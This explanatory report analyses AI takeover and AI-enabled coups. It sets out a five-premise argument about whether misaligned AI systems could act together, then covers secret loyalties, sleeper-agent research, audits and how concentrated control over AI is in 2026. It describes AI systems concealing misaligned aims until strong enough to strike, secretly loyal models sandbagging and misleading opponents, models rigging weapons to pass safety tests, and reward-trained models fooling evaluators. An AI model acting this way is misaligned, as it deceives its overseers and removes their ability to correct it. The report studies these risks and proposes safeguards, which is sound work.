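# AI Takeover and the Concentration of Power: Whether Misaligned AI Systems Could Act as One and Seize Control

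## What an AI takeover is and the steps of the argument

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control of a country, or of the whole world, for themselves and against people's will. No such event has happened, but the worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence that an international group of experts writes for policymakers. A related worry is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group of people seizes power illegitimately using AI systems that serve it. How likely either event is depends a good deal on how centralised control over AI is, and on whether separate AI systems would act as one.

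### Models, instances and agents

Suppose four thousand customers write to an airline's website assistant at once during a snowstorm. To them it looks like a single assistant. It runs on a *model*, a trained AI program. The model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model or retrain it. The airline probably does neither and instead pays a developer for access.

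The developer runs many copies of the model to serve four thousand people. Each running copy, called an *instance*, has its own task and memory. The instance that rebooks a family to Lisbon has no information about the lost suitcase that another instance is tracing. But all the instances use the same weights. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that every server loads the same model file and that the file never changes (quoted in Willison, 2024).

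An *agent* is an instance that has tools, such as ones to search flights, change bookings and pay refunds, and that works through a task over many steps. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight and may delegate tasks to other agents. Those agents can be copies of the same model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes one instance of Claude instructing other instances that work under it.

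The developer, the airline and the customer all influence what the airline's assistant does. The developer trains the model and sets the outer limits, and the airline adds its own instructions. (Anthropic gives the example of an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its answer as a forecast of delays.) The customer can then ask for things within those bounds. A customer's requests affect one conversation, while the airline's instructions affect every conversation on its website. The developer can alter every conversation anyone has with the model by changing its weights.

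A model is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that conflict with what its developers and users intend. If training rewarded the airline's model for each complaint it closed, the model might learn to wear customers down until they gave up. Researchers call this goal misspecification, because the reward is a poor stand-in for the real goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a similar experiment, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct without making them more accurate. Misalignment can also arise when a model draws the wrong lesson from good training data. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither case involves malice, and a model can be misaligned whether or not it is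 conscious.

A fault in a model's weights, such as a tendency to wear customers down, can appear in four thousand conversations in one morning, while an employee with the same fault affects only their own calls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of such "correlated failures" among agents built on one model, although it found little evidence of them so far in deployed systems. *Claude's Constitution*, written largely by Askell and Carlsmith, gives the duplication of errors across conversations as one reason Claude should be slow to take drastic steps on its own judgment.

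### Takeover, coup and concentrated power

Control, whether by AI systems or by a few people, is a form of power. Adapting the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power concentration is a matter of degree, and it existed in monopolies and dictatorships long before AI. Stead and Hobbs call it "extreme" only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grew very rich on AI would not meet this definition if voters in its country could still tax it and break it up.

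Stead and Hobbs have in mind human actors who use AI, but in a takeover the AI systems are themselves the actors. Their three parts otherwise apply unchanged, which is a first sign of how similar the two dangers are.

"Loss of control" is a broader term than takeover, though the two are often confused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for any scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without AI gaining any, because enough disruption can cause the loss by itself. If runaway agents wrecked the payment system and the power grid and then stopped running, people would have lost control of a great deal without anyone having taken over.

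To take over the world, AI systems would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority over everyone else to take control and keep it. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the term, notes that the advantage is relative to the opposition, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination can be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may have to be safe against every present and future attack. An AI system that brought down civilisation and was destroyed with it would have caused a catastrophe without ever having held a decisive strategic advantage. Seizing a single country takes less, because the AI systems need only be stronger than those who would defend it.

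Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who study AI-enabled coups, compare the two dangers as threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how the harm comes about.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the small group |

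"Superhuman" means better than the top human experts at the tasks that matter for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems. The work in the last row is much the same in both columns, but it serves different parties. In both columns, AI systems also replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a usurper used to need and who could refuse to give it. Askell and Carlsmith list the two outcomes together among those they consider most catastrophic, and they explicitly include Anthropic and its employees among the people who might attempt a coup.

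A human coup that relies on AI systems can also become an AI takeover. A coup leader who hands the army and the ministries to AI systems has few people left to help check on those systems, because most people oppose the coup. If the systems are misaligned, they may end up with the power and keep the leader as a figurehead for as long as it is convenient, even though the takeover looked like a human coup at the time.

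### The argument in five premises

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who doubts the takeover story, summarizes it in four steps. First, an AI agent, or a collective of them, develops values that differ from people's. Second, it hides this while it is weak. Third, once it is strong enough, it suddenly strikes and takes over the world. Fourth, it rules without constraint and remakes everything to suit itself, which is very bad for people. In Barnett's alternative, the first two steps still happen, but the AI agents never strike because they keep compromising and trading within a legal system that descends from today's. People probably keep substantial rights under that system, and perhaps much of their wealth, even if they become relatively powerless.

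The two pictures agree about differing values and about concealment. They part at the sudden strike, and a lot is packed into that step. Something unified has to exist in order to strike. It has to be strong enough. It also has to do better by striking than by trading. Barnett's phrase "or a collective" is where the hardest of these questions sits, since a collective of agents is not a single agent until something makes it act like one. Unpacked, the argument has five premises:

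1. Control over advanced AI runs through few points, so that one fault or one loyalty reaches many systems.
2. Those systems are misaligned.
3. They act together.
4. Together they could win.
5. They expect to gain by it.

The airline's developer is one of the "few points" in premise 1. The "fault" is an accident of training, like the habit of wearing customers down. The "loyalty" is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, deliberately given to the model by someone with access to the training process. This is known as a *secret loyalty*. In both cases, a single cause affects every instance because they all share the same weights.

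This report assumes premise 2 for the sake of argument, though experts dispute it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others give credence to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will be disposed to behave and where people will deploy them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the published threat models behind premise 2, including Ajeya Cotra's 2022 claim that, without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI is likely to end in loss of control. We set that dispute aside because a different set of objections is supposed to work even if premise 2 is true. On this view, the large number of users, developers and separate agents would keep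 power divided, and a misaligned system would be one source of trouble among many.

Premise 2 is that the systems have aims which conflict with their developers' and users' intentions. It doesn't require the systems to share the same aims. One model might aim to get complaints closed and another to get computing power, and the two could be rivals without contradicting premise 2.

Premise 3 requires a *coalition*, which is several AI systems acting together towards an outcome that each of them prefers. They don't need to share a goal, because each can prefer that outcome for its own reasons. Not every AI system has to join, only enough of them to win. How large or strong the coalition has to be increases with the number of capable systems that stay on people's side, so premise 3 is tied to premise 4.

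Premise 4 is a claim about the world, and premise 5 is about what the systems expect. The two can come apart. AI systems that wrongly expected to win might strike and fail, perhaps with many deaths, and that would be an attempted takeover. AI systems that could win might still expect to do better by trading, and that would be a version of Barnett's rival picture. (Concealment, his second step, has no premise to itself. It helps misaligned systems to stay in use, and it makes a coalition harder to stop.)

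### How the premises depend on one another

Roughly speaking, the argument needs each of premises 2 to 5. It fails if the systems are not misaligned, never act together, would lose, or see nothing to gain. Premise 1 is only one possible *reason to believe* premise 3, so the argument could still hold without it.

AI systems could come to act as one through centralised control or by agreement. If a single developer's model runs most of the agents that matter, those agents start out with the same weights and faults, and perhaps the same aims. But systems from different developers, with different aims, might also unite by agreement. Britain and the Soviet Union had no common government or ideology in 1941, but they fought on the same side because each preferred Germany's defeat to the alternative. Showing that control over AI is widely dispersed would therefore refute premise 1 but would not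 by itself refute premise 3, because separate systems could still agree to act together.

A little probability makes this exact. Write $C$ for "control is centralised" and $U$ for "the systems act together". Then

$$P(U) = P(U \mid C)\,P(C) + P(U \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C).$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that control is 80% likely to be centralised. Suppose also that the systems would unite with probability 60% if it is and 20% if it is not. The chance of unity is then 0.48 + 0.04, or 52%. If a critic proves that control is dispersed, the chance falls to 20%, which is much lower but not zero. How much this weakens the argument depends on $P(U \mid \text{not } C)$, the chance that separate systems would reach an agreement, which cannot be worked out from market shares or the number of developers alone. Separate systems would have to find one another, communicate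 and come to trust one another, possibly while people were trying to stop them.

Premise 1 could also be true and premise 3 false, because identical weights don't guarantee common action. Two copies of the airline's model might each aim to close the complaints in its own queue and be indifferent or even hostile to the other's success. Centralisation can also help prevent a takeover, because a developer who notices the fault in time can retrain the model or shut it down for everyone at once.

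The argument for an AI-enabled coup, by contrast, rests almost entirely on premise 1, because control by a small group is the second step of that threat model. Unity is also much easier to achieve, since systems that obey the same people can act together on orders without bargaining with one another. Evidence that control over AI is dispersed, and will stay so, would therefore count more heavily against a coup than against a takeover by the AI systems themselves.

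## How a few people could seize power with AI

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and on paper they commanded nearly every armed person in the country. Boris Yeltsin and other opponents gathered in the Russian parliament building. The plotters wanted Alpha, an elite KGB unit, to storm it, but Alpha's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

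Even dictators depend on other people, because soldiers can refuse orders, officials can stall and workers can stay at home. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought, starts from this dependence because it spreads power through a society whatever the constitution says. Large projects depend on people too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Anyone who wanted to do something on that scale had to persuade many people that it was acceptable.

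Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though mature democracies almost never have them. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an essay by a member of the group EuroSafeAI, attributes this to how governments protect themselves. Autocrats tend to set armed forces against each other, while democracies rely more on shared beliefs about who is entitled to rule, the number of people who can block a decision, and professional norms. These protections all depend on a usurper needing many people's help, so they would do little against someone who could use AI to do the work instead.

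Governments also need their citizens' work and taxes, which gives them a selfish reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served human interests reliably only because they needed human participation. If AI systems did most of the work, people could gradually lose their influence even if no one planned it, which would make it easier for someone to seize power. Forethought compares this situation to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable to their people. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less to fear from angry citizens.

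### AI workforces that obey one leader

Forethought describes three ways AI could let a small group do without followers. All three assume superhuman systems, far more capable than those of April 2025. In the simplest, a leader replaces the followers with AI systems that obey only that leader.

This could happen without anyone intending a coup. Suppose an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want ethical limits too, but management rejects them, arguing that they would hurt productivity. The system will then follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal, and it may be legal to tell it to give the next model a hidden loyalty. In government, a popular president might install AI systems throughout the executive branch and have them put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks.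 Officials might resign in protest, but more AI systems could replace them.

Cheap AI labour would also let leaders fully use legal powers they already have. Most governments lack the staff to enforce every law against everyone. With enough AI investigators, a president could have every opponent's tax returns checked for errors and leave supporters alone. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) similarly argues that in the United States, human limitations still constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations.

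AI systems could be built to refuse unlawful orders, as Alpha's officers refused theirs, and Forethought expects a good deal of pressure to build them this way, especially for military use. But it is hard to specify when they should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about what the law is. A system guarding a building may not have enough information to judge whether an order to seal the doors is legal. A leader with excellent AI lawyers could also prepare a justification designed to get the systems to carry out an unlawful order.

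Whether AI systems would refuse to take part in a coup also depends on choices people make beforehand, and some of those people may be the ones who would benefit if the systems obeyed. Military AI systems in 2025 followed instructions, and their human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. A weapon that refuses orders it judges illegal would protect against coups, but it would also be acting on its own judgment, which is alarming if that judgment might be misaligned.

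### Secret loyalties

If the public and the courts prevented open loyalty to a leader, someone could still hide it. A secretly loyal AI system would work like a spy, serving its institution well until its real principal (the person it is loyal to) needed something else. Officials, foreign governments and senior employees might all try to plant such a loyalty, but Forethought considers executives at leading AI companies the likeliest to succeed. It could spread from the company to an army as follows:

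1. A chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that openly obey the chief executive.
2. The chief executive orders these systems to make the next model secretly loyal. They prepare the training data and the code, and few people remain who would read either.
3. The new model helps to build its own successor and trains the same loyalty into it. Each later generation does the same.
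4. The armed forces adopt weapons that a secretly loyal model designed or controls. The weapons pass their safety tests, because the model has put great effort into making sure that they do.
5. The chief executive gives the order, and the weapons obey it instead of their commanders.

An old model has to deliberately build its loyalty into a new one, which it can do only if AI systems carry out most of the development. Each new generation is also another chance for someone to discover the scheme or for the loyalty to be distorted.

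Researchers have already built proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until a cue triggers them to act on it. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that training it into a prominent model took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. It is concerned about what happens once AI systems do that work, with no human colleagues there to notice.

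Detection methods will improve too, and hiding a loyalty may not always be easier than finding one. But auditors may have weaker AI systems than the company they are auditing, or may not get to see the training data. Even strict testing may come too late, because by the time an army buys a weapon, the models that designed it may have been secretly loyal for several generations. If the auditors rely on AI systems from the same company, those systems may share the loyalty.

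A secretly loyal model could help its principal well before any coup. It could hide how capable it is by doing poor work for everyone else, and it could give the principal's opponents bad advice on technical and political questions.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group might not need AI systems inside the government or the army if its own were much better than everyone else's. Forethought estimates that an AI company could run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030. The copies would work around the clock, so they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion human workers. The estimate relies on the big assumption that each copy would use computing power as efficiently as a human brain, but even a thousandth of the lower figure would be five million workers.

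If many people had access to such a workforce, they could keep one another in check. Forethought expects fewer people to have access over time, partly because one company pulls ahead of its rivals and partly because of changes inside that company. Employees of AI companies have often been able to use versions of new models with few safeguards. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to restrict this access, but a chief executive can demand an exemption, and a head of government can cite national security. Once AI systems do the research, fewer human researchers will need access too. Forethought noted that in April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

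The group could then use its AI systems to break into other people's systems. If one company's AI systems had designed most of a country's autonomous weapons, the weapons might share software flaws, and an attacker who found a few of these flaws could disable some weapons and take over others. Or the group could build its own weapons. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a long time, which makes it hard to hide. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company has already automated its factories when the government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive uses the factories to make thousands of tiny drones, which soon patrol the capital.

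Governments, however, can see a company becoming too powerful, and they have courts, police and an army to stop it. Data centres and factories are also large buildings that need electricity. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, doubts that this is enough if AI progress becomes very fast. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) points out that the police and the army may come to need AI to defend against other AI. If only the leading company's system is good enough, they will depend on that company to protect them from its own AI. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra ties both possibilities to the speed of progress. If progress is slow, a government has years to notice and respond.

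A reader of Cotra's essay, writing as Linch, thought it much more likely that the state would partly or completely take over AI companies. The executive branch would then decide what the most advanced models were trained to do. That would address the risk of a company becoming too powerful, but it would give control of the same systems to people who already command an army.

### From an automated army to a coup

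In one scenario, a president governs the country that leads the world in AI while a rival power is rearming. AI researchers are improving weapons so quickly that an army with last year's weapons could lose to one with this year's. The generals know that autonomous weapons are risky and ask for long trials. The government replies that the rival will not wait, and the army begins to replace soldiers with AI-controlled robots and drones.

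The president, as commander-in-chief, asks that these systems obey presidential orders, which is reasonable because soldiers are supposed to do the same. The manufacturers train the systems to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which comes first if the two conflict. This might be an oversight, or the president's staff might have worked to keep the question unsettled, but either way nobody has yet done anything illegal.

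Meanwhile, AI systems are taking over work in the ministries. The president uses them to plan election campaigns, look for unused emergency powers and bring cases against opponents. At this stage, newspapers still report what is happening, judges hear challenges and some officials resign in protest. The president loses some of these fights but has a much larger and more skilled staff than any opponent. The electoral commission also now relies on AI systems that the president's office supplied.

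Then the legislature moves to remove the president. The president declares an emergency, has an AI system draft a long legal opinion in support, and orders the robots to surround the parliament. Their training doesn't clearly resolve the conflict, and the legal opinion persuades them to carry out an order like the one that Alpha refused.

A president could use AI to seize power from parliament even if much of the army were still human. In past coups, a few battalions have been enough when other forces stayed out of it, often because the plotters had made success look inevitable. A general strike would give workers little leverage if AI systems could run the ports and power stations. Ordinary dictators have to keep their generals happy, but a president who could replace people with AI could dismiss even the supporters who made the coup possible.

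This path could fail in several places. It requires large numbers of fully autonomous weapons, the gap in their training has to go undetected in testing, and the human soldiers have to stand aside. Tests that included a president with a clever but false legal argument might expose the gap years before a coup. But every step before the last has a respectable justification, so the president's opponents would have to block a popular defence programme over a coup that nobody had yet attempted.

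Controlling one country is also far from controlling the world. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) suggests that someone seeking global control might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI. 80,000 Hours is more cautious about the step from national to global control, because no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions.

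### How likely such an outcome is

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate, one of a set carried by Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

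More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, which need not involve a coup because the autocrat is already in power at home. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, an obstacle that an alliance between the two removes.

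These numbers combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can show what the guesses imply together and whether they contradict one another, but not whether they are right. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and nonplus gives wide ranges around the figures. It would be a mistake to base an argument on the difference between 23% and 15%, or even between 23% and 35%.

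The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving and developers solving alignment. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and that developers would then have a 50% chance of solving alignment. The scenarios nonplus considers would contribute 0.23 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 9%, to the overall probability of rule by so few people. Scenarios in which alignment fails would need a separate estimate. The 23% also isn't the probability of an AI-enabled coup, since a president could seize one country without gaining control of humanity's future, and a junta of forty would be too large to count.

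The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total probability because it rests on an argument that others can check. Unlike company leaders, heads of government already command armies and can claim a right to be obeyed. A critic who thinks, like Cotra, that a company could outgrow its government within months would shift some of the probability back to companies.

### Rules, audits and several suppliers

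Forethought first proposes rules about what people may use AI for, which developers would write into the documents that set out how their models should behave and into their contracts with governments. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around security measures or plant a secret loyalty. Other rules address particular routes to a coup.

| Route to a coup | Forethought's proposed rule |
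|---|---|
| A leader commands loyal military AI | No single person controls enough military systems to stage a coup |
| Military AI has a secret loyalty | The armed forces use AI from several independent developers |
| A group hacks military AI | Defenders get the strongest hacking tools first and use them to fix weaknesses |
| A group secretly builds weapons | Several public bodies oversee AI weapons research and any factory that could quickly switch to weapons |
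| A government undermines democracy from within | Government AI serves no party's interests |

The rule about control could give each officer command of a small group of weapons, so that a general could direct a large force only through human subordinates. Or it could require several people to approve any order to a large force, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Forethought also suggests a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and off-switches that work without the AI system's cooperation.

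Rules do little to stop a model that only pretends to follow them, so Forethought recommends audits for hidden loyalties, ideally by outsiders who can examine the inside of the model, its training data and the history of the code that produced it. Developers can make tampering harder by dividing the work among separate teams and having more than one person review all code. They can also take a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends and check it regularly, which would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty that was already there. A team of testers would also try to plant a loyalty under realistic conditions to find out whether these defences work against the company's own senior staff.

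Buying from several suppliers limits the damage from any hidden loyalty that the auditors miss, but only if the suppliers use AI models from different developers. If three arms manufacturers all design their robots with the same developer's model, all three could deliver robots with the same hidden loyalty. Models from several comparable developers can also monitor one another.

Cotra would require companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, so that no company could keep a secret advantage. Forethought would share planning and strategy tools widely but keep weapons research among a few overseers, because making it public could arm terrorists. Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would have to verify that companies complied with each of Cotra's rules.

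A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might be strong enough to abolish these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but still expects them to help. A government can't rewrite its contract with a supplier alone, and abolishing a safeguard that works well and imposes little burden would look suspicious. Many potential usurpers are also probably opportunists, who would never seek a way to seize power but might use one if it became available. This seems right about opportunists, but it is less reassuring about an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies, one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimates, because contracts and legislative oversight would not bind such a ruler.

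### Whether rule by a few people would be worse than rule by AI

Davidson and colleagues consider AI-enabled coups about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. Davidson has also argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI systems doing so, although most people would presumably prefer a human ruler to a machine.

One argument that a takeover by people could be worse than one by misaligned AI is that ruthless and vindictive people are probably overrepresented among those who seize power illegitimately. Some tyrants have wanted their enemies to suffer, a motive that a misaligned AI system seeking computing power would not have. AI systems also learn from a vast amount of human writing, and their developers try to train them to be decent. Even if that training failed badly enough for a takeover to happen, it might still leave the systems with some concern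 for people.

Even the worst rulers of the past eventually died, but Forethought warns that a ruler who no longer needed human allies could also leave AI systems to pursue that ruler's goals indefinitely after dying.

One reason to fear a takeover by misaligned AI more than one by a human is that a human ruler would almost certainly want a world with people in it. Even a selfish ruler has family, friends and a wish for admiration, and could make everyone else comfortable with a tiny share of the world's wealth. A misaligned AI system might have no use for people, and humans could go extinct as a result. AI systems that had taken over the world would also have shown that they were willing to override people, so the good behavior of today's assistants would be weak evidence about how those systems would rule.

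Which outcome is worse depends mostly on a misaligned system's aims, which nobody knows yet. If the system is indifferent to people, human rule looks better in most cases, though a cruel and permanent tyranny might be worse than extinction. If its aims are mostly decent with some serious flaws, Davidson's ranking becomes much more plausible.

Some measures reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk of a human coup, or the reverse. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project could help against misaligned AI by ending the race between companies, leaving more time for safety work and making the weights harder to steal. It would also give whoever ran the project the exclusive access that a coup requires. Forethought advises against such a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. According to Cotra, keeping several companies level with one another would prevent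 any of them from dominating, but a tighter race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe.

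## How centralised control over advanced AI is

Premise 1 of the takeover argument is that control over advanced AI is concentrated at a few points, and the argument for an AI-enabled coup depends almost entirely on this premise. But there are several kinds of control over AI. Before an airline can put an AI assistant on its website, one or more organisations must make chips, house and power them, train a model on them, keep the model's weights and decide who may use it. A government can intervene at any of these stages. A company can dominate one stage and depend on other companies for the next.

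| Layer | What control over it allows | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Deciding who gets computing power at all | A handful of designers, most of them using one manufacturer |
| Data centres | Cutting off a developer's computers | Five US companies own about 70% of capacity |
| Training | Deciding what a model learns and whom it obeys | Three leading companies, with roughly eight others behind them |
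| Weights | Running, copying or retraining a model | The developer, or anyone with the hardware if the weights are public |
| Deployment | Deciding who may use a model, and for what | Mostly the developer |
| State power | Overruling the companies | Mainly the US government, then China's |

### Chips and data centres

Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon design most of the world's AI chips. All of them except Huawei rely mainly on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, for their most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Buying is also concentrated. Nvidia's four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

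Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of the computing power delivered since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

Most of the companies that own AI chips don't train the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a direct competitor. A company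 with the best model could therefore be unable to run it if the owners of the computers it rents cut off access.

Google comes closest to controlling every stage of AI development. It owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, designs its own chips and trains one of the leading models. But about half of that computing power goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic.

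The split between owners and users may not last. Suppose, as Epoch AI does for illustration, that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share after $t$ years is then

$$20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t,$$

which is about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. By then, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did, which would mean more than doubling a worldwide investment that is already near $1 trillion a year, every year. These ownership figures are also ageing quickly. If the world's AI computing power tripled again during 2026, as Epoch AI expected in May, about two-thirds of what is running at the end of the year is newer than the estimates.

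### Training and the weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in training advanced AI. The companies that follow them are xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China.

The three leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have models of similar capability, and none has kept a clear lead for long. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at release, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic's model was still ahead at software engineering. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Fable 5.1, while GPT-6 Astra and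 another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, shared first place. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined it in first place within days.

Close competition between developers limits what any one of them can do to the others. It offers less protection against a fault or a secret loyalty in a model, because each developer trains its own model alone, and the very large number of instances running that model would share the problem.

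Control over the weights is more widely spread, because some developers publish them. Anyone with the hardware can run and alter these *open-weight models*. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control of a model once its weights are published. A government that wanted to withdraw the model would have to find every copy.

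Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points from January to May 2026. The two figures are only roughly consistent, since 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace. The real gap may be wider than the measured one, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them harder for the tests. Mantell and Stewart put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

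Models six months behind the most advanced ones are still quite capable. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but that had not yet reached users.

Open weights give many people access to capable models, and nobcan revoke that access. But the strongest open models come from a few Chinese companies, so training them is about as concentrated as training closed models. If one of those companies planted a hidden loyalty in a model before publishing it, every downloaded copy would start out with that loyalty. Outsiders could examine the weights and try to train the loyalty away, which they can't do with a closed model.

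### Deployment

Comparisons between released models leave out the models that companies don't release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) described an Anthropic system that the company had no plans to sell but that staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than its Mythos model had made earlier in the year.

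By November the gap between internal and public models seemed to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and hard or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Mills's sources were anonymous and gave no scores, but there is also public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

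Advanced AI may be less dispersed than it looks, because the four-month lag of open-weight models is measured against models that companies have released. If companies' internal models were, for example, another three months ahead, the best open-weight model would be seven months behind them. Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead the internal models are, or which company has the best one.

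Safety is a good reason to hold a model back, but doing so creates the same exclusive access that could help a small group seize power. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's own use of it also matters. If the model is misaligned, its most important users may be the engineers building its successor.

### State power

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Hundreds of millions of people lost access because the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

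The Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict what may leave the country or reach foreigners. The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It argued that this jailbreak revealed only minor flaws that rival models could find without one. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic announcement that Willison (2026) quoted, and the company began restoring access the next day.

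Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, rather than under an order. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. An executive order of 2 June had stated that it created no mandatory licence for new models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has one anyway, since no developer will treat a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. It warns that an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other party. The think tank is a left-leaning opponent of the administration, and its election example is hypothetical. But the rules were still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even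 the list of models they covered was unclear.

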